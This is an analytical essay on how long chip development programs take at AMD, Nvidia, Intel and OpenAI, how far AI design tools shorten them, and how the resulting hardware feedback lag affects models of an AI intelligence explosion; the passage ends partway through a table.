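Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, described a "constantly leapfrogging set of design teams" in *An Interview with AMD's CTO Mark Papermaster* (Cutress, 2019). When one team finishes a chip, it moves on to a later generation while another team is still working on the one in between. By late 2019, AMD had finished designing Zen 3 and had two teams developing Zen 4 and Zen 5, according to TechRadar's *AMD's future plans for crushing Intel and taking over the world*. Zen 3 went on sale in November 2020, about a year after AMD finished the design.

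Clark said AMD redesigns the core about every three years and makes one large derivative in between, which takes 12 to 18 months. A second derivative usually isn't worth the effort. AMD has been slower in practice. Its new designs (Zen, Zen 3 and Zen 5) came out 44 and 45 months apart. Zen 4, a derivative of Zen 3, was in development by late 2019 and went on sale in September 2022, so it took nearly three years or more. Clark's 12 to 18 months may cover only the busiest part of the work.

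Papermaster also said that AMD could sustain a new generation every 12 to 18 months, but the next two generations after Zen 3 each arrived about 22 months after the previous one. Tom's Hardware's *An interview with AMD's Mike Clark, the Father of Zen* counts five generations in seven years, or one about every 21 months. The table's 18-month figure also includes Zen+, a light update from 2018.

With five to six years of development and 44 months between new designs, AMD would have had between one and two new architectures in progress at a time. That fits Papermaster's account of leapfrogging teams.

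### How late customers' lessons arrive

Because its development programs overlap, a company fixes the main features of several later chips before customers have used the current one. The table below is again based on a 48-month program with a feature freeze at month 12 and a release every year.

| Chip | Architecture work starts | Feature freeze | First volume shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 48 |
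| B | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 60 |
| C | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 72 |
| D | Month 36 | Month 48 | Month 84 |
| E | Month 48 | Month 60 | Month 96 |

Chip B's features freeze at month 24, two years before chip A ships. Chip D's features freeze just as A ships, before customers can have learned anything from using it. If customers need six months to discover that A lacks an important feature, they can tell the company at month 54. The first chip that can include the feature is E, the fourth generation after A, which ships four years after A does.

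In general, the number of generations until the lesson can reach customers is

(time from freeze to shipment + time customers need to learn) ÷ release interval, rounded up

Here that is (36 + 6) ÷ 12 = 3.5, which rounds up to 4. With a release every 24 months, it is 1.75, which rounds up to 2, and those two generations also take four years. A company with one team and no overlap would start its next chip when A ships at month 48, freeze it at month 60 and ship it at month 96, the same month as chip E. Overlap therefore doesn't delay the missing feature, but the company ships three more chips (B, C and D) without it.

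Under the same assumptions, the first Nvidia generation that can use customers' experience of Vera Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026, will probably be the one due in 2030. If Nvidia instead freezes features at month 24 of a four-year program, it could be the 2029 generation. Nvidia can also learn from AI companies before they receive the finished machines, so it may learn some lessons earlier.

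The company's engineers learn about a chip much sooner than its customers do. Clark told Cutress that architects recognise bad decisions as much as a year before the first tape-out. If chip A tapes out at month 33, they could know by month 21, three months before chip B's freeze. But it can already be too late to fix chip A, because later decisions depend on earlier ones, and undoing an early one would mean redoing much of the design. AMD had this problem with power use, because its engineers lacked good enough tools to measure power early in a design. By the time they could measure it, correcting a serious problem would have ruined the schedule, so they had to create new tools for Zen.

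Companies can make smaller fixes without waiting for the next feature freeze. AMD's first Zen chips had a circuit problem and ran only when engineers kept them very cold, so AMD fixed the circuit in a revised version of the same chip. A derivative can include larger changes that fit the existing design. If customers take six months to find a problem and the derivative takes 18 months, the improvement arrives two years after the original chip, though software can improve even sooner.

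The feature freeze is also less strict than the table suggests. Clark said the original high-level plan for Zen looked very different from the finished processor, although the plan's basic structure survived. He added that AMD can respond to competitors surprisingly quickly, though it still feels like a long time.

### What overlap costs

The main cost of developing a chip is labor. Work on Vera Rubin had taken 15,000 engineer-years since design began, according to a film shown during Huang's January 2026 keynote and transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. If the work had taken three to four years by then, it occupied an average of 3,750 to 5,000 engineers, while Nvidia was also developing later generations. Intel's Sandy Bridge needed more than 1,000 engineers at its peak, though it was one processor and Rubin required six new chips.

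Nvidia normally limits this work with a rule that no new generation should change more than one or two chips. Huang said the company broke the rule for Rubin because smaller transistors alone could no longer provide enough improvement. But Nvidia kept the standard rack design, because Huang thought changing its roughly 80,000 components every year would be wasteful.

A company also must pay for several programs before the first one earns anything. In the example above, by the time chip A ships, the company has funded 48 months of work on A, 36 on B, 24 on C and 12 on D. That is 120 program-months, compared with 48 for a single program. The difference in cost is smaller than this, because programs need fewer engineers in their early stages. AMD was short of money while it developed Zen and had to protect the program's budget from the rest of the business. Clark said one of the hardest problems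 was keeping the team together, and many people left.

A company with separate, overlapping teams can release new architectures more often, but passing on experience is harder because the engineers who learn from one chip may not be the ones designing the next. Intel's Pentium 4 took five years, and about 90% of its team had worked on the earlier Pentium Pro, according to *Comms held Pentium 4 team together*. Most of the engineers therefore knew the previous design's faults at first hand, but Intel went five years between new architectures. AMD's lead architects stay with a design until customers are using it, so that they learn which of their decisions were bad. This also keeps them from moving full-time to another chip as soon as the design is finished.

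Overlapping programs often share equipment and specialists, which can create queues. Harvard Business Review describes drug researchers who waited three to four months for tests that took little more than a week, because the company kept its testing department busy all the time. Chip teams that share emulators or a packaging group could face the same problem. The usual remedy is to keep some capacity spare, which costs money. The manufacturer 3M, for instance, has long scheduled its product developers at 85% of capacity.

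The same article reports that one branch of the military found that overruns grew with the fourth power of a project's duration, so doubling the planned length would make overruns 16 times as large. The article gives few details, and military projects may behave differently from chip programs, but the finding is another reason not to lengthen every program by splitting the same engineers among more of them.

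### Why hiring takes years to help

Adding teams increases the number of releases only after a full development time has passed. Suppose a company has two overlapping 48-month programs and releases a chip every 24 months, with the next releases due at months 12, 36 and 60. At month 0 it hires enough engineers to run two more programs, hoping to release a chip every year. The first new team starts immediately and delivers its chip at month 48. Until then, the company releases chips only at months 12 and 36, as it would have without the new teams.

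Nvidia must have started work on Blackwell Ultra well before Huang announced the switch to yearly releases. His plan surprised Wall Street in mid-2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Blackwell Ultra came out in 2025. A four-year program started after the announcement would have finished in 2028. Blackwell Ultra also needed less time because it was a derivative chip.

Adding engineers to a program already under way may not shorten it much either. Suppose a chip is 18 months from shipment, with six months of design and verification left, followed by three months of fabrication and nine months of testing, revisions and production ramp. Even if doubling the design team halved the first stage, the company would save only three months, and fabrication would take as long as before.

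The real saving would probably be smaller. Experienced engineers have to stop their own work to teach the new ones, and more groups have to coordinate their changes. Ten groups form 45 pairs that may need to agree on something, while 20 groups form 190. Intel reduced this problem by training Penryn's engineers early, in Haifa.

Extra machines can help more than extra people when engineers are waiting for computing time. According to Harvard Business Review, adding simulation capacity is often relatively cheap because it mainly means buying computers and software licences. Nvidia's extra emulators helped in the same way in the 1990s.

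### What gives way when a chip is late

Apple drops features rather than delay a launch, as The Information reported it did with the iPhone 14 Pro's graphics. In the 1990s, Nvidia could implement an unfinished feature in software instead. AMD passes ideas that don't fit a chip's schedule to the team working on the next generation, Papermaster said.

When its 10 nm process was late, Intel kept releasing chips every year, but without the new process or the designs that depended on it. In AnandTech's words, tick-tock became "Tick-Tock-Optimization-Optimization-Optimization". Desktop chips still got new generation numbers, although the core design stayed the same.

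AMD has let its release dates move, with 22-month gaps after Zen 3. Papermaster defended this flexibility in 2019, before those gaps, arguing that phone chips have to be ready for the holidays every year, which can leave some performance unused, while AMD could take a little longer to finish a design properly. He had an obvious interest in presenting AMD's schedule as better, but Apple's experience with graphics supports his general point.

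Nvidia can now adjust how many systems it delivers and what it counts as a launch. NVIDIA (2026) announced the launch of Rubin on January 5, and Huang said the same day that it was in "full production". All six chips were back from the factories by then, but customers were not due to deploy them until the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). In late November the bank Nomura cut its estimate of 2026 Rubin deliveries to 1.63 million units and moved more deliveries into 2027, partly because of production constraints, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). By this outside estimate, Rubin can count as a 2026 product even though many customers receive it later.

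### Factories, launch dates and derivatives

Much of this difference comes from who owns the factory. Intel's designs were tied to its own process nodes. Apple, AMD and Nvidia buy manufacturing from outside companies, mainly TSMC, and can stay on an older process if the newest one isn't suitable. AMD, for example, made Zen 3 on the same 7 nm generation as Zen 2. The three companies still have to reserve capacity early, and Papermaster said waiting times get longer with every new process generation. A serious delay at TSMC would affect all three, although it would also hold back many of their competitors.

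The companies also differ in how much freedom they have over launch dates. Apple has the least, because of the iPhone, and Nvidia had little in the 1990s, because of PC makers' two seasons. Intel could more easily absorb a delay of a few months. Nvidia has more freedom now because its AI customers buy all year round and it can start with a small number of racks while production grows.

Finally, the companies differ in how many of their releases are new designs. Apple's phone chips come closest to a full new architecture every time, while about half of the other companies' releases are derivatives. Designers with an idea that needs a new architecture may therefore have to wait much longer at AMD than at Apple, even though both companies had several programs in progress at once.

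## What AI design tools do to the length of one program

Chip companies now use AI in most stages of design and report large gains, but most of these gains are saved engineering hours or better circuits, which don't necessarily bring a chip to customers sooner. Evidence about whole programs is also slow to appear. A four-year program that shipped in 2026 began in 2022, before most of today's AI tools existed, and one that starts with the 2026 tools will ship in 2030.

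### NVCell and the standard cell library

Bill Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, gave the best-known example in March 2026 at GTC, the company's annual conference. Each time Nvidia moves to a new process node, it has to redo its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits (such as logic gates) that make up larger ones. PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on AI* quotes Dally as saying this used to take eight people about ten months. A program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU.

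All the ordinary cells in a library have the same height, so the aim is to make each one as narrow as possible without breaking the factory's design rules, such as how close together two wires can run. Ren, Fojtik and Khailany (2021), in *NVCell*, describe how the first version worked:

1. Placement: the program puts the cell's transistors in two rows, then keeps swapping, moving and flipping them. It scores each arrangement on its width, its rule violations and how easy it looks to wire.
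2. Routing: a genetic algorithm generates many ways of wiring the cell, combines parts of the good ones and keeps the best.
3. Correction: a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, adds short pieces of wire to remove the remaining violations. It gets a large reward for removing violations and a small penalty for every step.

The researchers trained the correction agent on a single cell, and it worked on every other cell they tried, because violations depend only on what is nearby.

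Dally said the results match or beat the human designs in size, power use and delay, but the published results are a little more modest. The 2021 version produced error-free layouts for over 92% of more than 1,000 cells. Of these, 15% were narrower than the existing versions, under 2% were wider and the rest were the same width. *NVCell 2* (Ho, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher error-free share of 98.9%. At that rate, engineers would have to finish about 30 cells in a library of Nvidia's size. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) reports that complex cells that store data remained difficult, and that adding a language model made such cells up to 19.4% smaller on a 2 nm process.

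Ten months may be a high baseline. In their conference slides, Ho and colleagues gave "a few months" as the time needed for a library, with most of the layout still manual. The 80 person-months of labour saved is just under seven engineer-years, or about 0.04% of the 15,000 engineer-years Nvidia counts for Vera Rubin.

### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before it. A program finishes sooner only if that chain gets shorter.

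Suppose engineers can start laying out a chip once they have both the first finished code, at month 18, and a cell library. If the library team starts at month 6 and takes ten months, it finishes at month 16, two months before anyone needs the library. A tool that builds the library overnight would finish at month 6, but layout would still start at month 18, so the company would save no calendar time. If the library team instead has to wait until month 12 for the factory's design rules, it finishes at month 22 and delays layout by four months. In that case, the overnight tool would save four months.

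Dally's figures don't show which case is closer to Nvidia's. The largest customers get the design rules early, so they have plenty of time to build a library. But the rules can change before they are final, and a late change is a much smaller risk for a team that can redo its library overnight.

Verification is more likely to hold up a chip. Dally called it the "real long pole" before tape-out, meaning the task the rest must wait for. Nvidia is looking for ways to use AI to verify its designs faster, but for now it still has to emulate them and run experiments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

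Verification is also harder to automate than cell layout. A program can check a small cell against a complete list of rules and return a pass or fail. A whole GPU can be in far more states than anyone could simulate, so engineers have to choose what to test. They also have to decide what the correct behaviour is.

Nvidia's other AI tools mostly save labour or improve circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes PrefixRL, which designs arithmetic circuits and produced a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than the equivalent from standard design software. ChipNeMo, a language model that Nvidia trained on its own design documents, answers junior engineers' questions that would otherwise take up senior engineers' time. That could shorten a program if other work is waiting on the senior engineers, but Dally presented it as a gain in productivity. According to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to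 the next frontier of AI* (2026), he would like to ask for a new GPU and have it finished a couple of days later, but he said this is a long way off.

### If design were ten times faster

Even a tool that sped up every design task would not shorten fabrication, testing or the production ramp. Suppose those stages take 18 months of a 48-month program, and design, including architecture and verification, takes the other 30. Making design ten times faster would cut it to 3 months and the program to 21, so the program would be about 2.3 times faster (48 ÷ 21). Amdahl's law gives the same answer, where p = 30/48 is the share of the program spent on design and s = 10 is the design speedup.

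| Change to the 48-month program | New length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-month task off the critical path becomes instant | 48 months | None |
| Half the design stage becomes ten times faster | 34.5 months | 1.4 times |
| All design becomes ten times faster | 21 months | 2.3 times |
| All design becomes instant | 18 months | 2.7 times |
| All design becomes ten times faster, and better verification saves six months of revisions | 15 months | 3.2 times |

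The second row is perhaps the closest to Dally's description, in which AI speeds up many tasks but not yet verification. Once design takes three months, making it instant saves only three more, so most of the remaining gains have to come from the other 18 months.

AI design tools can also shorten a program if they catch errors that would otherwise require the chip to be fabricated again. Few first chips are good enough for production, so this could save many companies several months. The tools can't speed up fabrication itself much, because a wafer takes about the same time to process no matter how quickly engineers designed the chip.

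### Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the best evidence so far that AI has shortened part of a real program. It reached tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. James reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the time the company's models saved "was very surprising to us".

Tom's Hardware considers 18 to 24 months usual. By OpenAI's count, the team saved 9 to 15 months against that range. Shan and colleagues start counting at the first hires, which reduces the saving to 2 to 8 months.

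It's hard to say how much of this saving came from AI, because nobody developed the same chip without it for comparison. OpenAI also credits close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Broadcom's reused logic would have saved time even without AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but in the same passage they mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team.

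Still, OpenAI's use of AI probably did save calendar time. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, described engineers launching hundreds of AI agents to work on verification, circuit area and timing closure (adjusting a design until every signal arrives in time). Verification and timing problems often delay tape-out.

The months after tape-out look much more ordinary.

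| Milestone | Date | Months after tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 0 |
| First chips in the laboratory | About May 2026 | 6 |
| First deployment | End of 2026 (planned) | 13 |
| Production ramp | 2027 (planned) | 14 to 25 |
| Full output | First half of 2028 (planned) | 26 to 31 |

The May date is an estimate based on Shan and colleagues' remark in late August that OpenAI had been testing real chips for only three months. The last date comes from Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, who expects production to reach "full tilt" in the first half of 2028 and describes the late-2026 stage as small prototype development. If the record-breaking nine-month period began in February 2025, full output would come 35 to 40 months after that start, and the nine months would be about a quarter of the total.

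AI did help with software after tape-out. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company got three AI models that weren't in its original plans running well on the chip within two months. This makes the chip more useful when it arrives, but it doesn't increase the number the factory produces in 2027.

### Other companies' claims

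To measure the effect of AI on a whole program, an outsider would need start and shipment dates for two similar chips, one designed with the new tools and one without. None of the other prominent examples includes these dates.

Google has used AI for several years to help design its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). At GTC, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, pointed to the success of AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system for arranging a chip's components. Computer Weekly's account of the talk has no figure for how much sooner a TPU reached Google's data centers as a result. Layout is only one stage of the program, so, as with Nvidia's cell library, time saved there may not shorten the whole program if a parallel task takes longer.

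Suppliers of design tools make the boldest claims. Siemens EDA advertises up to ten times less design time, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*. The start-up Cognichip promises to cut design from months to days and explains its claim in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and "design time" can mean anything from the time for one block to the time for the whole design stage. Even if it means the whole stage, a tenfold cut would make the 48-month program only 2.3 times faster.

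Synopsys, another large supplier, announced seven specialised design agents in September 2026 and expected to make them generally available by the end of the year, according to Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Early customers may already have tried them, but their effect on a flagship program won't be known for years.

AI agents can already design a small processor with very little human help. The agent in *Design Conductor* started from a 219-word specification and produced a processor roughly as capable as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. Its developers tested the design in simulation but didn't have it manufactured, so the project provides no evidence yet about the months after tape-out.

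Siemens' industry survey doesn't show a general improvement either, since first-silicon success fell as these tools spread. Chips also became more complicated over the same period, so the tools may have helped without fully offsetting the added complexity.

### What companies do with the saved effort

If AI did shorten a 48-month program to 21 months, the company could ship each chip 27 months sooner. It could instead keep releasing one chip a year and run an average of 1.75 programs at a time (21 ÷ 12) rather than four. If it kept running four, it could release a chip about every five months, but it would have to pay for many more sets of masks and find customers who want to switch that often.

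A company could also keep the 48-month program and use AI to design a better chip. If the features are frozen at month 12 and tape-out is at month 30, the engineers have 18 months of work between them. If AI reduced that to two months, the company could leave the feature list open until month 28 and still ship at month 48. With yearly releases, a new idea would then take an average of 26 months to reach customers, down from 42. Nobody could detect this change from the launch dates or the length of the program.

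OpenAI seems to have used AI to tape out its Jalapeño chip sooner and to improve it. In August it wrote that AI's work on the arithmetic circuits let the team fit more computing power into the chip "on schedule". According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a fuller report OpenAI published on November 18, OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, and AI's changes eventually shrank the logic in the chip's vector units by about 13% and in its matrix units by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

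AMD has so far used OpenAI's models to improve its chips. The same summary reports gains of up to 14% in power, performance or area on important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI says this was about a year's worth of normal design progress in under five months. That is at least 2.4 times the normal pace for optimising those blocks, but AMD hasn't said that any chip will ship earlier as a result. AMD put some of the improvements into a chip that it recently sent for manufacture and is saving others, already finished, for later versions.

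Nvidia's choice is less clear. It uses agents to try many more architectural options early in a program, and it developed six new chips for Rubin, which suggests more ambitious designs. But its budget has also grown enormously, which could explain the ambition without AI. Nvidia still releases new architectures two years apart.

There is also some evidence that companies are running more programs. In August 2026, OpenAI was well into developing a second chip and had begun planning a third, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), although the first, Jalapeño, hadn't yet reached its data centers. AI may have freed some of the engineers for this. But OpenAI would have needed to overlap its programs anyway to release chips regularly, since Jalapeño won't reach full output until 2028.

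## Chip development time in arguments about AI takeoff

If AI can design better chips, and better chips can run better AI, each can keep improving the other. The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who created AlphaChip at Google, founded the start-up Ricursive Intelligence to apply this idea to chips. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the company wants AI to design more powerful chips faster and so accelerate AI itself.

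The speed of such a loop depends on how much AI improves with each turn and on how long a turn takes. Nvidia releases a better AI chip every year, but this does not by itself show that the loop can turn once a year.

However, each turn of the feedback loop lasts as long as the feedback lag, which is the time from an improvement in AI to when the chips it helped design are running AI work. The lag includes the wait for a chip development program that can use the improvement, the rest of that program, and the installation of the new chips in useful numbers. Releasing chips more often shortens only the wait for a suitable program.

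### Three turns in twelve years

Suppose a company ships a new chip every January and spends four years developing each one. In January 2027 it gets an AI system good enough to improve its designs, and from then on it starts developing each chip with the best AI its newest chips can run. The chip started in January 2027 ships in January 2031. A better AI system runs on that chip and helps develop the chip started in January 2031, which ships in January 2035. The chip started then ships in January 2039.

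The company ships 12 chips in those 12 years, but no chip has more than three turns of the loop behind it.

| Chips shipping in January | Number of chips | Turns of the loop behind them |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2030 | 3 | 0 |
| 2031 to 2034 | 4 | 1 |
| 2035 to 2038 | 4 | 2 |
| 2039 | 1 | 3 |

The chips of 2028 to 2030 were already in development when the AI system arrived. AI helped design the chips of 2032 to 2034, but it was running on hardware that people had designed without it, so those three chips are also products of the first turn.

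If every turn doubles the level of AI, three turns multiply it by 8, while twelve would multiply it by 4,096. These figures include only the gains from the loop. Human engineers, better factories and new software would still improve AI every year between turns.

### The growth rate with a lag

Counting turns makes progress look like a staircase, and someone might object that frequent releases would smooth it into something much faster. A small piece of mathematics shows that they wouldn't. Let A(t) be the level of AI at time t, and suppose AI improves at a rate equal to a times its level one lag (L) earlier, because the chips now arriving reflect the AI that their designers had back then:

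rate of improvement at time t = a × A(t − L)

If AI grows exponentially at a steady rate g, its level is e^(gt) and its rate of improvement is g·e^(gt). The equation becomes g·e^(gt) = a·e^(g(t − L)), and dividing both sides by e^(gt) leaves

g = a·e^(−gL)

Because g appears on both sides, solving the equation takes a computer or trial and error. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ g. The table uses a = 1 per year.

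| Lag | Growth rate g | Doubling time | Growth over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.7 years | About 160,000 times |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.2 years | About 900 times |
| 18 months | 0.48 | 1.4 years | About 330 times |
| 4 years | 0.30 | 2.3 years | About 37 times |

With a four-year lag, AI was at 30% of its present level when engineers began designing the chips now arriving. AI therefore improves at 30% of the rate it would with no lag.

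The equation doesn't include the release interval, so these doubling times assume that a company releases slightly better chips continuously, which no company can do. With yearly releases, an improvement also has to wait an average of six months for the next program, so the lag becomes 4.5 years and the doubling time about 2.5 years. With a release every two years, the doubling time is about 2.6 years, so releasing chips twice as often speeds up the loop by only about 6%.

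The lag also reduces the benefit of making AI a better chip designer. Raising *a* from 1 to 10 cuts the doubling time from about eight months to 25 days if there is no lag, but only from 2.3 years to about one year if the lag is four years.

The calculation uses a = 1, a round number not based on data. The equation assumes that the lag never changes, that all progress comes through new chips, and that doubling the level of AI exactly doubles its contribution to the next chips. It also treats the "level of AI" as a single quantity, which real AI systems don't have. The doubling times are therefore useful for comparing different lags, but not as forecasts.

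### When returns increase

Many takeoff models assume increasing returns, so that doubling the level of AI more than doubles its rate of improvement. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last, and in the standard equations AI becomes infinitely capable by a specific date. Few if any modellers expect this to happen, and they take the result as a sign that something the model leaves out will prevent it.

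In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows how much this result depends on the length of a turn, which he calls the generation time. The standard equations make the rate of improvement depend on the current level of AI, as if a turn took no time. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec from 1999 wrote such equations for AI labour that speeds up Moore's law, which is close to the chip loop. If the generation time is fixed, AI can't become infinitely capable in a finite time, however much each turn adds, because only a finite number of turns fit in that time.

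Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a model with an explicit delay. Using published estimates for software research, they calculate that the AI level would reach infinity in about 17 months without a delay. Any fixed delay prevents this, but growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of the AI level (roughly, its number of digits) is multiplied by a fixed factor over each delay period. Their value for that factor is about 1.39, so the number of digits doubles every 2.1 delay periods, or about every six months with a three-month delay and every eight and a half years with a four-year delay.

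The value of 1.39 comes from software, so it may not hold for chips. But the result shows that a very large takeoff is possible even with a long lag. The lag mainly affects how much warning people would have.

### Three loops with different lags

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, gives the most detailed account of these lags. It separates three feedback loops that people often treat as one, and measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

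| Loop | What AI does | Time lag | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Many months | About 65% | 1 million times |
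| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years | About 80% | 100,000 times on Earth |

They say a loop accelerates if each step in capability arrives sooner than the one before. They think the chip technology loop is more likely to accelerate than the software loop, partly because each past doubling of investment in hardware research has brought about five doublings in computation per dollar. The chip technology loop may therefore be stronger than the software loop but take longer to start. All three of their percentages would be lower if they accounted for regulation and other human obstacles.

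Davidson and colleagues' lag of "many months" is much shorter than the four years used above, mostly because it starts later. In a footnote, they explain that factories can start making a new design within weeks, and that the delay comes from making enough copies. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so they estimate that making as many new chips as already exist would take about 12 months. A company could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a bigger share of the new chips.

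The "many months" estimate leaves out the years spent designing the chip, presumably because AI would be doing that work very quickly by then. It also seems to leave out testing and revisions. With those included, chips such as Rubin and Jalapeño take a year or more to get from tape-out to data centers. "Many months" is a fair description of that stage, but it covers the whole feedback lag only if design takes almost no time.

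Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, cites interviewees who thought that an AI specialised in chip design and working 100 times as fast as people might raise computation per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 over the next year. A "perfect" graphics processor might raise it by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, and the note considers what would follow if that gain took only two years.

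The one-year gain probably could not come from programs that start after the AI designer arrives. At 100 times human speed, the 30 months of design in the earlier examples would take about nine days, but the other 18 months would remain. The gain would have to come from chips already in development or from much faster manufacturing. The interviewees may also have meant finished designs rather than chips in use.

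Davidson and colleagues count research at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, as part of the chip technology loop. They agreed with a reader who objected that improvements to these machines must take longer than months because they often require new factories.

In an appendix, they separate the two kinds of work. A new chip design can often go straight into an existing factory, but a new lithography machine has to be built and installed before it makes any chips. They still don't expect the slowest part to set the loop's pace, for two reasons. One is that AI will speed up the quickest parts first, and the resulting progress will shorten the longer lags. The other is that the slower parts often contribute little to overall progress. The second reason holds for their example, basic materials science, but not for lithography, since they count ASML's research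 among the main drivers of chip technology.

### The hardware delay in Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson had included a chip delay in an earlier model, which he described in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He defined takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that getting from the first to the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run. The extra compute would come from better software, more computation per dollar and more spending, with AI speeding up the research. Across 10,000 simulations, the median takeoff in the general economy lasted about three years.

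Davidson's model has a setting called "hardware adoption delay", the number of years between a chip's design and its commercial release. His best guess is one year, an average over improvements that do and don't need new factories. His cautious value is 2.5 years, about the time it takes to build a new factory, and his aggressive value is zero, for new designs that existing production lines can make immediately. After release, new chips still take months or years to become a significant share of the world's computing power.

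In the growth equation above, with a = 1, a one-year lag gives a doubling time of 1.2 years and a 2.5-year lag gives 1.8 years. A four-year lag gives 2.3 years, which is outside Davidson's range. As in Forethought's work, the delay starts once the design exists. The model counts research as improving hardware as soon as researchers do it, and then applies the delay. Davidson based the relationship between research and results on historical data, so it may already include some of the usual design time, but when AI speeds up research in the model, it speeds up that design time too.

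The length of this delay could matter a lot near the end of takeoff. In the median simulation, computation per dollar doubles every 2.7 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.3 years (less than four months) when it is one year away. If the delay were four years instead of one, much of that late improvement would reach data centers three years later, probably after the end of takeoff as Davidson defines it.

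The effect on Davidson's headline result is probably smaller. He varied each setting from its cautious to its aggressive value, and the hardware delay isn't among the seven he found most important for takeoff speed. In his model, software and higher spending can make up for slow hardware. His test doesn't show what a four-year delay would do, but he told a reader that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

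Davidson's model originally predicted that AI able to do every cognitive task would arrive in about 2040. With newer data, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had expected. If those dates are right, most of the computing power used to build that AI will come from chips already in development.

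### Models since 2025

Newer takeoff models often leave out the chip loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a software-driven loop in which the stock of computing power stays roughly constant, and mentions AI-aided chip design only in a note. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, does include hardware, which improves through its own research process at a rate users can vary.

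The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates software research but not automated hardware research or production. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, therefore adjusts the results by hand. He acknowledges that hardware has longer lead times than software but thinks "a year might be enough" for hardware and wider economic automation to make a substantial difference. Partly for this reason, he puts the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%.

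Three years is shorter than a four-year chip program. Lifland's adjustment could still be right, since it includes factory output and the wider economy. AI might increase production of existing designs well before it delivers a new one. But a new chip architecture that AI began at the start of those three years could contribute only if it took much less time to develop than chips do today.

The gap is even wider if takeoff runs at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the group's estimate for that case as 1.5 years from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A 48-month chip program that started when coding was automated would be at month 18 by the end of that period, before tape-out in the examples above.

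### Replies that shorten the lag

A defender of the yearly loop can reply that chip design can benefit from better AI without waiting for a new chip program. Engineers can switch to newer AI at any point and, as AMD has done, add improved circuits to a chip before tape-out. The lag for such changes is little more than the time from tape-out to shipment. Derivative chips can include somewhat larger changes, shipping perhaps 18 months to two years after the idea.

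This does answer the argument about lag, but only for improvements that fit into an existing plan. Suppose half of the loop's strength comes from changes with an 18-month lag and the other half from new architectures with a four-year lag. With a = 1, the equation becomes

g = 0.5·e^(−1.5g) + 0.5·e^(−4g)

and the doubling time is 1.8 years. It would be 2.3 years if every improvement needed a new architecture and 1.4 if none did. Whether half is a sensible share is unclear. AI's published gains so far are mostly in individual circuits, while much of Nvidia's improvement from Hopper to Blackwell needed larger changes.

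AI could also speed up all the chip programs already under way. Suppose a company has four chips in development, and AI suddenly makes the 30 months of design ten times faster for all four but leaves the other 18 months unchanged.

| Age of the program when AI arrives | Design work left at the old speed | Months until shipment without AI | Months until shipment with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | None | 12 | 12 |
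| 24 months | 6 months | 24 | 18.6 |
| 12 months | 18 months | 36 | 19.8 |
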